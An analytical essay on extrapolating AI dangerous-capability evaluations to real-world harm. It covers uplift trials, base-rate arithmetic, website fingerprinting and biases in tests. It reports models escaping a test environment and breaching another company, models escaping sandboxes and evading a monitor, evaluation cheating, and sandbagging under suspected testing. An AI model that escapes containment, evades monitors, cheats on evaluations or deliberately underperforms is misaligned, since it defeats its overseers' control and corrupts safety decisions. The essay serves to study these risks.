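# From controlled tests to the real world: extrapolating the results of dangerous capability evaluations of AI

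## What is being claimed when a test result is carried over to the world?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with little biology training correctly answered about 17% of a set of hard biology problems when they could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and about 5% when they had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that the group with AI did not do significantly better. In that group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI.

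Both studies are dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and governments run such tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and surveillance. Both teams wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should concentrate on uplift. A model that produces alarming text adds little danger if people could have found the same text with a search engine.

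Nearly all of these evaluations are closed-world tests, in which the tester fixes the set of tasks or candidates, controls the conditions and usually knows that a correct answer exists. The statements that worry people are open-world claims about real use, where a correct answer may not exist and nobody controls the people, the systems or the defences. For example, "AI raises novices' scores on virology questions" reports a closed-world result, while "AI makes a biological attack by an amateur more likely" is an open-world claim. Testing novices on more questions would not establish the second statement.

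The laboratory trial was also a closed-world test. Participants handled living cells and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but the investigators had equipped the laboratory, chosen the tasks and defined success. The two tests differ in how many real-world conditions they include, but applying either result to an actual attack still requires extrapolation.

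### From a score to a harm

Forecasting harm from a test score involves five quantities: the model's score, the performance of a person using the model, the chance that a real attempt succeeds, the number of attempts, and the resulting harm. Each link between them requires an assumption.

Inferring a person's performance from a model's score assumes that the person can get the same results from the model as the tester did, and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' capability. On one benchmark, however, novices with AI beat the best model. A model's score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well its users will perform.

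Sometimes people play almost no part in an attack. In July 2026 the developer OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as a case of models doing much of an attack by themselves. For cyberattacks, then, a model's own score can bear directly on the chance that an attempt succeeds, whereas a biological attack still needs people to do the physical work.

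The next step, from performance in a test to success in a real attempt, assumes that the test tasks fairly represent the real ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. That result supports a prediction of about 60% on further questions from the same set, but real targets do not come from the set, and performance on them could be lower or much higher. Uplift trials have a related problem. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that a rigorous trial requires investigators to supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

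Real attempts also have many steps. Suppose an attempt has five, and a novice completes each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The attempt then succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of every step to 70%, the attempt succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raises only one step to 70%, the attempt succeeds about 9% of the time. A test of a single step cannot distinguish these two cases, so it cannot show how much AI raises the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

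Multiplying a success rate by the number of attempts in the last decade assumes that AI won't change how often people try. AI might lead to more attempts even if it helps less than it appears to, because people are more inclined to try what looks feasible. Uplift trials give no evidence on this, because the investigators assign the task to participants and pay them for their time. The evidence has to come from intelligence, crime records or expert judgement.

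Last, estimating harm from the number of successful attempts requires assumptions about what each success does and how defenders respond. CSIS observes that AI can produce propaganda but not an audience that trusts it, and can explain uranium enrichment but not supply the centrifuges. Defenders also have the models. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which would otherwise have taken days.

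The answer at every link depends on who is acting. CSIS compares the path to the goal to a ladder, where each actor already has some rungs (money, expertise, equipment, access) and AI adds a few of the missing ones. The same added rung may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the goal but leave a novice far short of it. A claim about a model's uplift should therefore specify who is using the model and for what task.

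### Population, setting and time

To extrapolate a result is to extend it beyond the conditions in which it was measured. In AI testing, people use the word for three kinds of inference, which can fail for different reasons.

One kind of extrapolation keeps the task the same but applies the result to a larger population, or to one where the thing being looked for is rarer. Suppose an identification tool gives a wrong name in 1% of the cases where no true match exists. A test with 100 such cases will produce about one mistake. At the same error rate, a search over ten million cases will produce about 100,000, and if only a few dozen true matches exist among them, almost every name the tool gives will be wrong.

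Moving to a messier setting changes the task itself. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester builds a system with a flaw and hides a token behind that flaw. A model that solves most of them has shown that it can find a flaw in a system that contains one. A company's network may have no such flaw, and its staff may notice the search. The Frontier Model Forum says these exercises capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats.

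The third move is to future models. Hong and colleagues tested the models available between June and August 2025. Anyone who cites their result in late 2026 as proof that AI is no help to a novice at the bench is extrapolating across more than a year of new releases. Someone who reads a rising line of benchmark scores as proof that the next model *will* help is extrapolating too. Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this openly, with a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

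U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift, each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and analysts estimate the β coefficients from trials on older models. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift without a new trial, and save the expensive trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This assumes that an extra point on a benchmark adds the same uplift in the new model as it did in the old ones. That may hold for a minor update, but it is harder to believe for a model that works in a new way, such as one that can watch a video of the user's lab bench.

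Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about forecasts in general. Developers hope that harmless precursor skills will appear some time before the dangerous ones and so give warning. This assumes that the precursors exist, can be measured and appear early enough, and Barnett and Thiergart find little support for any of these assumptions.

Someone who predicts from a question-set score that "AI will soon let thousands of amateurs do this" is making all three moves at once. Assessing each move separately helps because their errors can run in opposite directions. An effect may be smaller in a messy laboratory but larger with next year's model, and a forecaster who ignored both could be right by luck because the errors happened to cancel.

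### Three ways to state the same uplift

Even within a single test, the size of the uplift can be expressed in more than one way. In the computer-based biology study, for example, success rates were roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 17% ÷ 5% | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | about 3.9 |

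The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. When success is rare in both groups, the chance of failing is close to 1 in each, so the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. Otherwise the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, sometimes much further. If AI raised a success rate from 50% to 80%, the risk ratio would be 1.6 and the odds ratio would be 4.

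Odds ratios are easily mistaken for risk ratios, which makes effects sound larger than they are. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but the accompanying confidence interval is for an odds ratio, and the success rates they report imply a risk ratio of about 3.4. A reader who multiplied 5% by 4.16 would expect the AI group to score about 21%. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Readers can't work out the success rates from that ratio alone, since it could mean a rise from 5% to about 20% or from 50% to about 82%.

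The difference in success rates is the natural measure for estimating harm, because the number of extra successes equals that difference multiplied by the number of attempts. A thousand attempts at 17% yield 120 more successes than a thousand at 5%. But the difference is also the measure least likely to stay the same in a new setting. Real attempts might be far harder than the test and succeed only 0.1% of the time without AI. If the risk ratio of 3.4 carries over, the rate with AI is 0.34%, and a thousand attempts yield two or three extra successes, compared with 120 if the 12-point difference carries over. The test can't show which of these measures, if either, stays constant, so an analyst who picks one is making an assumption about the world that changes the estimate about fiftyfold.

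Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored on different scales. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. They propose treating an infinite ratio as a sign that AI has enabled someone to do something they could not do before, which deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible in a large trial, but in a small one the control group may have scored zero by chance. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the usual 95% standard.

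### What hangs on the step

Developers base decisions on these inferences. Several have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model has one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

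The thresholds are claims about what AI systems can do in the real world. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; in effect since July and still listed by Anthropic as current in early December) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. No one can directly test whether a system meets that description. Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a strong overall argument about risk.

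In practice, the evidence comes mostly from closed-world tests, and Frontier Model Forum describes how developers use them. Developers may compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think novices need but lack, or have novices act out a large part of a threat scenario with and without the model. Developers commonly judge bottleneck results against human expert performance. If novices with AI perform far below that level, developers may infer that the bottleneck remains.

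Comparison with expert scores gives better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Novices given AI by Zhang and colleagues outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Yet models of much the same generation made no significant difference to how many novices finished the core tasks in the laboratory. Outperforming experts on questions therefore removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but does not show that it is dangerous.

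A claim about how much a model adds to risk also depends on what the model is compared with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model released today could offer much more help than the tools of 2021 but almost no more than a rival product already on sale. Both findings would be correct, but the first describes how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the second describes how much one more release adds.

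How a safety framework handles uncertainty can matter more than any single test score. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out this capability in Astra, a model then in development, though it had not shown that Astra had it. OpenAI nonetheless paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the monitoring overhead at about 20% of compute. The same test results would not have triggered these measures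 under a rule that required proof of the capability.

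## Why does precision fall when the thing sought is rare?

An identification tool with a low error rate can still be wrong about almost everyone it names when true matches are rare. Testers usually report the tool's recall (the share of real cases it finds) and its false positive rate (the share of other cases it flags by mistake). Anyone acting on the results also needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision depends on both of those figures and on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything the tool examines. In a closed-world test, the tester sets the base rate by choosing the cases.

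### Deriving precision from Bayes' rule

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate q. Real cases that the tool flags make up a share b × r of everything it examines. The other cases make up a share 1 − b, and the tool flags a fraction q of them. Precision is the number of real flagged cases divided by the number of all flagged cases:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × q)

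The fall in precision follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for how likely something is given a piece of evidence, which here is that the tool has flagged the case. Suppose a tool with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines a million cases.

| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | about 99% |
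| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 on average | about 10,000 | about 0.01% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows. Its accuracy, the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, rises from 94.5% in the top row to about 99% in the others because most of the cases there are negatives, which the tool rarely gets wrong. When one case in a thousand is real, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, so high accuracy is very weak evidence that a tool can find rare things.

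The pattern is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by r/q, which is 90 for this tool. If half the cases are real, the odds go from 1:1 to 90:1. If one in a thousand is real, they go from 1:999 to about 1:11. A factor of 90 is strong evidence, but a flagged case is still probably not real if the starting odds are a thousand to one against, let alone a million to one.

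Reducing false positives therefore raises precision far more than finding more of the real cases. At a base rate of one in a thousand, perfect recall would raise this tool's precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Many tools give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off, so operators can often reduce false positives by making the cut-off stricter, though this usually lowers recall somewhat. Published figures for recall and false positive rate describe the tool at one cut-off, so a low precision calculated from them does not prove that the tool would fail at a stricter one.

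### More candidates, more chances of a false match

The cases so far each involved a single yes-or-no decision, but many searches compare one query, such as an anonymous post, with every member of a pool of candidates. The false positive identification rate is the share of queries with no true match for which the system still names someone. This rate grows with the size of the pool, even if the system's accuracy on each pair stays the same.

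Suppose each comparison with a wrong candidate has a chance f of producing a false match. The chance that one comparison produces no false match is 1 − f, and the chance that N comparisons all produce none is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% in a pool of 1,000 candidates and 63% in a pool of 100,000. In a pool of a million, a false match is almost certain, and there will be about ten on average. If the right person is in that pool and the system finds them, their name will be one of about eleven. Keeping the chance of a false match at 1% in a pool of a million would require an f of about 1 in 100 million.

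Pool size and base rate are separate problems. An investigator might search a small pool for people who are rarely in it, or a huge pool for people who are certainly in it. If the pool is large and true matches are rare, the problems compound, because the false positive identification rate replaces q in Bayes' rule.

The formula holds only if the comparisons are independent and share the same f. Real errors tend to cluster. Bland writing, for example, resembles many people's, while distinctive writing may resemble nobody else's. Suppose that 1% of queries are bland, with an f of 1 in 1,000, and that the rest never produce a false match. The average f is still 1 in 100,000. In a pool of a million, each bland query will produce about a thousand false matches, and the other 99% will produce none. Applying the formula to the average f would predict errors on nearly every query.

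Clustering of this kind makes the formula too pessimistic. The formula can also be too optimistic if testers measure f on random strangers but the real pool is full of relatives, colleagues or people who write about the same subjects, because f is then higher in use than in the test.

### What a test without errors can prove

If precision depends so heavily on a low false positive rate, a tester needs some way of showing that the rate is low. Suppose a tool makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: a test with no errors in n trials excludes, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. (The approximation is slightly too cautious for tiny tests.)

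A thousand trials without a false positive are thus consistent with any false positive rate up to about 0.3%. For a tool with 90% recall and a base rate of one in a thousand, precision could then be anywhere from about 23% to 100%. At a base rate of one in a million, it could be as low as 0.03%. For at least half of the flags to be correct at that lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to be below about 9 in 10 million, and showing this would take more than three million trials without a false positive.

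Reusing the same material does not solve the problem. A thousand writing samples by different people give almost 500,000 pairs, but one odd sample affects 999 of them, so the pairs provide far less evidence than 500,000 independent trials would. A small test cannot confirm the low error rates that a search for rare targets needs, and it can't rule them out either, since a superb tool would also make no mistakes in a thousand trials.

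### Intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem long before anyone tested chatbots for dangerous capabilities. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to software that watches computers for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines log a million records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate would be 2 in 100,000.

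If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms would be real. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson grouped the day's records into 100,000 events, so that would mean about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

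A security officer could perhaps investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, detectors that flag unusual behaviour mostly had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best detectors that look for signs of known attacks came close to the required rate. However, the largest test of detectors for known attacks used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced new attacks. False alarms did not increase, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks and left the harmless background traffic the same.

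This argument assumes a base rate, as Axelsson acknowledged, and it also assumes that each event is judged separately. Someone using a stolen account for days leaves many traces, and a defender who combines them can do better than the calculation implies. Defenders also have options between investigating every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposed "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to a detector's signals.

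### Website fingerprinting

Research on website fingerprinting shows more clearly what happens when a closed-world test gradually opens up. Tor is a network that hides which websites people visit by encrypting their traffic and passing it through three relays, computers run mostly by volunteers. Someone watching the connection between a user and the first relay cannot read the traffic, but can see the timing and direction of the data and use a machine-learning classifier to try to recognise the website from this pattern.

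Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* (2013) defined the closed-world version of the test, in which the classifier is given only pages it was trained on. In the open-world version, the attacker monitors certain pages, but users may also visit any other page.

By 2014, researchers had reported success rates above 90% for website fingerprinting attacks on closed sets of 100 pages. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) built an open world of about 35,000 pages, with an attacker who monitored only the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. In a world of 30,000 pages, if users were equally likely to visit any page, only 0.4% of the classifier's positive results would be correct.

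But people visit Google much more often than the average page. From the browsing logs of 80 people paid to work in a simulated office, Juarez and colleagues estimated that the four home pages made up about 3.5% of visits, which raised precision to 53%. They used the same classifier in both calculations, so the whole difference came from the assumption about which pages users visit. They also suspected that a real government would care more about obscure pages, such as an entry on a whistle-blower's blog, which would have a much lower base rate.

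The classifier also did worse when conditions changed. Its accuracy on 100 pages fell from 77% to about 10% when a second page was loading in the background, and it fell below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed. Juarez and colleagues then added a step that rejected low-confidence answers. This removed 63% of the false positives without reducing recall, but precision remained low. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, attributed the low precision to researchers designing attacks to maximise recall, although precision matters more when people seldom visit the monitored pages.

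All this work used visits generated by automated browsers, whereas Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, used genuine Tor traffic. They ran a final relay, where the website's domain name is visible, so they knew which site each visit went to. Accuracy was above 95% for a set of five popular websites, but below 80% for 25 and below 60% for 100. They suggested that when more sites are monitored, an unrelated visit is more likely to resemble one of them, which is the same pool-size effect.

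The errors were also concentrated on certain websites. For 45 of the popular websites, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of visits, but for six others it missed more than 90%. Classifiers trained on artificial visits performed very badly. On the most favourable set of five sites, one had an average precision (a summary of precision across all cut-offs) of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for a classifier trained on genuine traffic.

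Part of the reason may be that real browsing is so varied. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) recorded 13.9 million genuine connections to 1.1 million domains, and about 80% of the domains appeared only once. Artificial datasets mostly consist of repeated visits to popular pages.

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) disputed this pessimistic conclusion in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, arguing that Cherubin and colleagues had handicapped the attacker. The final relay reveals the domain but not the page, so Cherubin's classifier had to learn many different pages under one label, sometimes from as few as ten examples. A real attacker can visit the pages of interest and label each one correctly. Shadbeh and colleagues did so, and mixed these visits into a background of real Tor traffic.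 Their best classifier had 92% recall and 96% precision when one visit in eleven was to a monitored page.

They could not tell which difference mattered most, because the earlier data were private. It may have been that Cherubin and colleagues trained on data from the last relay for an attack at the first. But *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) corrected for this and still got poor results, which suggests that the labels or the shortage of examples mattered more. If that is right, the 2022 test reflected real users but understated what a competent attacker could do.

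One visit in eleven is still a high base rate for a sensitive page. At 90% recall, the classifier's false positive rate was about 0.2%, which implies a precision of about 31% when one visit in a thousand is to a monitored page. A stricter cut-off would raise precision. With a false positive rate of about 0.05%, the classifier still identified more than three-quarters of the visits to most of the monitored pages, and 75% recall at that rate would mean a precision of about 60%. Where Shadbeh and colleagues saw fewer than ten false positives, they used a statistical upper bound instead of the observed rate because so small a count can understate the true rate, which is also the reason for using the rule of three.

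But their monitored visits were still artificial, and the same classifier's recall fell from 95% to 58% over six months without retraining. The two teams differ over how good a classifier an attacker can build, not over the arithmetic of base rates. The later result makes the attack look considerably more practical than the earlier one did, at least against pages that are not too rare.

### Who pays for the false positives?

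Low precision protects people only if checking false positives costs the attacker something. If checking a flagged case costs c, finding one real case costs about c divided by the precision. If one case in a million is a target, an attacker using the tool with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have to check about 11,000 flagged cases for each real one. At one cent per check, this would cost about $110. If each check takes an investigator several days and costs $1,000, it would cost about $11 million.

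In software attacks, wrong answers are often easy to weed out, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) either works or does not. An attacker with a copy of the target program can have an AI model propose thousands of exploits and discard the failures automatically. Precision then hardly matters, as long as at least one exploit works. It matters more if the attacker has to try the exploits on someone else's live network, where every failure may alert the defenders, or if people send unchecked reports of flaws to a program's maintainers, who then have to check them.

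There is usually no such quick test for whether a name belongs to an anonymous account, but partial checks can still help a lot. Suppose a second tool also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first tool's. At a base rate of one in a thousand, counting only the cases that both tools flag would raise precision from 8% to 89%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. If both tools make the same mistakes, the second adds almost nothing. For website fingerprinting, Cherubin and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can sometimes learn from another source whether anyone on Tor visited a particular site at a particular time, which would eliminate many false matches.

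Some attackers don't need to check whether each person flagged is the right one. Suppose a government uses the same tool to find and punish the 1,000 people who wrote banned posts in a population of a million. The tool would flag 900 of them and 9,990 other people. The list would be of little use to prosecutors who had to prove each case in a fair court. A government willing to arrest everyone on it would catch 90% of the people who wrote banned posts, but more than nine in ten of those arrested would be innocent.

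## What does a controlled test leave out, and which way does each omission push?

A tester who knows the base rate and the size of the candidate pool can correct for them with arithmetic. Other differences between a test and real use change the success rate itself, and nobody has a formula for those. Some make AI look more capable than it would be in practice, and others less capable. The direction can also depend on the user and what they need from the model.

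### Omissions that make AI look more capable

Testers usually cover the steps that are easy to score. If the real task has other steps at which the model or its user can fail, the score overestimates performance on the whole task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) to write a simple phone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Coding benchmarks test the writing but not the accounts, forms and review that follow. The agent needed avoidable help only once, in those later stages, when it lost track of login details it already had. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The omission mattered little here, because Apple still published the app. It may matter much more in biology, where the untested steps include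 work with living material.

A test can also overstate capability if its tasks resemble the model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that test questions leak into that data, and that any task defined precisely enough to score automatically can also be trained on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness using 544 questions that are easy for people. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle after its key condition has been changed. A test that used the original riddle would miss this mistake.

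Some high scores come from cheating. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that finds a way round a hard task may get the same mark as one that completes it. Finding the way round takes some skill, but not the skill the score is supposed to measure.

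Many tests have no defenders, so an attack that would set off an alarm still counts as a success. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitoring program watched them. The program caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated actions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Those escapes would all have counted as successes in a test without defenders. In the weakest sandbox, however, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm. A test without defenders therefore overstates the danger more when the attack is easier to notice.

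Users may also get less out of a model than testers do. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored below the models they were using. Testers also sometimes have a better version of the model. The sandbox test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not have used.

A high average score can hide unreliability. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 families of questions, each made up of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering all four versions correctly on four tries each, 16 right answers in all, averaged 86%. The single-try score therefore overstates a model's ability at any task that one mistake would ruin, such as an intrusion that has to stay hidden for weeks.

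This benchmark probably overstates the problem for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering the original versions of the questions correctly 91% of the time on a single try.

### Omissions that make AI look less capable

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability,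 but can't rule out that it has more.

In the same example, though, a score of 71% would have overstated what the model could do for someone who only typed requests into a chat window. The higher score describes a skilled team with special tools and the lower one describes a user without them, so neither is the model's "real" score. Barnett and Thiergart thought this gap might shrink as developers trained models to act as agents, because the tools would then add less.

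Small budgets have a similar effect. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum, its score on the stricter measure rose from 35% to 68%. With extra reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. A tester who limits reasoning will therefore underestimate some skills far more than others.

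Longer tasks can be expensive to test. In one experiment, Anthropic's models built a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) at a cost of about $20,000, according to Kapoor and colleagues. A hundred such runs would cost $2 million. A government could spend that much on a single important attack, but few testers can spend it on each capability they check.

Refusals can lower a model's score without showing whether it has the skill being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs in the sandbox experiment, and the 45% rate of undetected escape in the weakest sandbox excludes refusals. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, only about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The 16% figure is the better guide to what happens when someone simply asks the model, but the 45% figure is better if an attacker gets around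 the refusals or steals the model and retrains it.

Models also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), limits on how often they can use a service, or buttons that don't respond. The App Store agent needed human help five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. An automated test might have counted any of these as a failure, although a person could clear such obstacles in minutes. An attacker running one operation would probably do that, but an attacker running ten thousand couldn't clear them all by hand, so the failures are evidence of how well the model would work at that scale.

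### Many steps and many attempts

The chance of completing a task falls with the number of steps and rises with the number of attempts. If a task has ten steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Now allow a second try at each step. Both tries fail 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1%, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 0.99^10, or about 90%. In general, with n steps, k tries at each and a success rate of p per try, the chance of completing the task is:

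(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

One retry per step therefore removes most of the loss, provided the agent can detect that a step has failed and the failure does no lasting damage.

Repetition matters even more when success is rare. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a tester who makes 50 attempts will see no successes about 60% of the time, and may conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who makes 500 attempts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once. But this only helps if they can recognise a success. Otherwise, about five of their 500 results will be good, but choosing one at random still gives them a 1% chance of picking a good one.

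These calculations all assume that the tries are independent, and Kelly and colleagues' data show how wrong that assumption can be. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best five models averaged 86%, because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

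For the same reason, extra tries at the same question barely helped the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time with one try, and right at least once 97.9% of the time with four. When errors cluster like this, long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts, but retrying the same task helps less.

An average success rate of 1% can therefore mean very different things for someone who makes 500 attempts:

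| What lies behind the 1% | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 99% |
| One target in 100 always falls and the rest never do; every attempt is on the same randomly chosen target | 1% |
| The same mix of targets, but every attempt is on a different one | 99% |
| Every attempt has a 1% chance, but each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good | 17% |

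A criminal who will rob anyone gains a great deal from being able to try again easily, but an attacker who wants one particular target may gain almost nothing. An alert defender can take away most of the benefit, even if the attempts are otherwise independent. By contrast, an agent that works out why it failed can do better than it would if its attempts were independent. A success rate averaged over many test tasks does not distinguish between these cases, so testers would have to report results for each task and each try.

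### Can errors in both directions be left to cancel?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI can do. Scores can be too high because developers can train for any task with a clear scoring rule, and because benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work. Scores can also be too low because benchmarks need hundreds of cheap, automatic runs, which rules out large budgets and human help with incidental obstacles. These runs also yield an average, though the concern may be what a model can do at its best. Each score therefore reflects both the capability and features of the test. Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings, which people then study closely.

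Defenders of benchmarks can reply that many decisions only require comparing models. If a test understates two models by the same amount, it still shows which is more capable. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their alternative is bad at comparing models, because results can vary more between runs of one model than between models. A single success under good conditions is also weak evidence of how often a typical attempt would succeed.

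This is a good defence of benchmarks as long as the errors stay the same from one model to the next. They may change if the newer model has trained on more tasks like those in the test or refuses more often. The defence also doesn't support absolute claims, such as whether a model can do something at all. Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument about those. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel, and an analyst who knows only that a score could be too high or too low should widen the range around it.

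### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly and so appears less dangerous than it is. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

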